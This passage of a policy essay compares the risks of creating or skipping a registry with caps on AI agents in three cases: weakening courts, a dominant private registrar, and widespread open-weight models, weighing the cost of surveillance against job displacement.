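Where courts are weakening, building an unnecessary registry is a worse mistake than going without a needed one. A government that ignores rulings could use the registry to stop the lawyers, journalists and opposition parties who might restore the courts, which would make the mistake harder to correct. The cap on agents would probably also work poorly, because such a government would be tempted to give extra agents to its friends. Going without a registry would leave workers exposed to displacement, and some would never recover their careers, but a later government could still tax AI companies, create jobs or limit agents at large employers. Even a country with strong courts when it builds the registry may have weak ones 15 years later.

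If one private registrar becomes dominant, a complete registry may appear without any law. Suppose one company's checks become so useful against fraud that nearly every bank and shop requires them. If the company also sells agents, it profits when people use more of them and has little reason to enforce a cap. People could then suffer both surveillance and displacement. Here the worse mistake is to give this company's registry the force of law. A working government could undo that by separating the registrar from the business that sells agents and letting customers move to a rival, but this would get harder each year as more software came to depend on the old system. Doing nothing is also risky, but a legislature could reduce that risk before any company becomes dominant by guaranteeing that people can use essential services without a registered agent.

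If capable open-weight agents are widespread, a complete registry requires the most surveillance and prevents the least displacement. Enforcing a cap would mean monitoring private computers. A legislature could repeal the monitoring law, but people would find it hard to be sure the monitoring had stopped. Going without the registry would be the less harmful mistake, since it would have prevented little displacement. Nobody can undo the release of the models, because copies would survive any ban. Rules for large employers would still reach many of the agents that replace workers, because a company with thousands of agents is likely to use a data centre, and inspectors can question its managers and examine its accounts. Open-weight agents would also give people like Ruth's neighbour a way to organise that no registrar could switch off, as long as other people's agents were free to answer.
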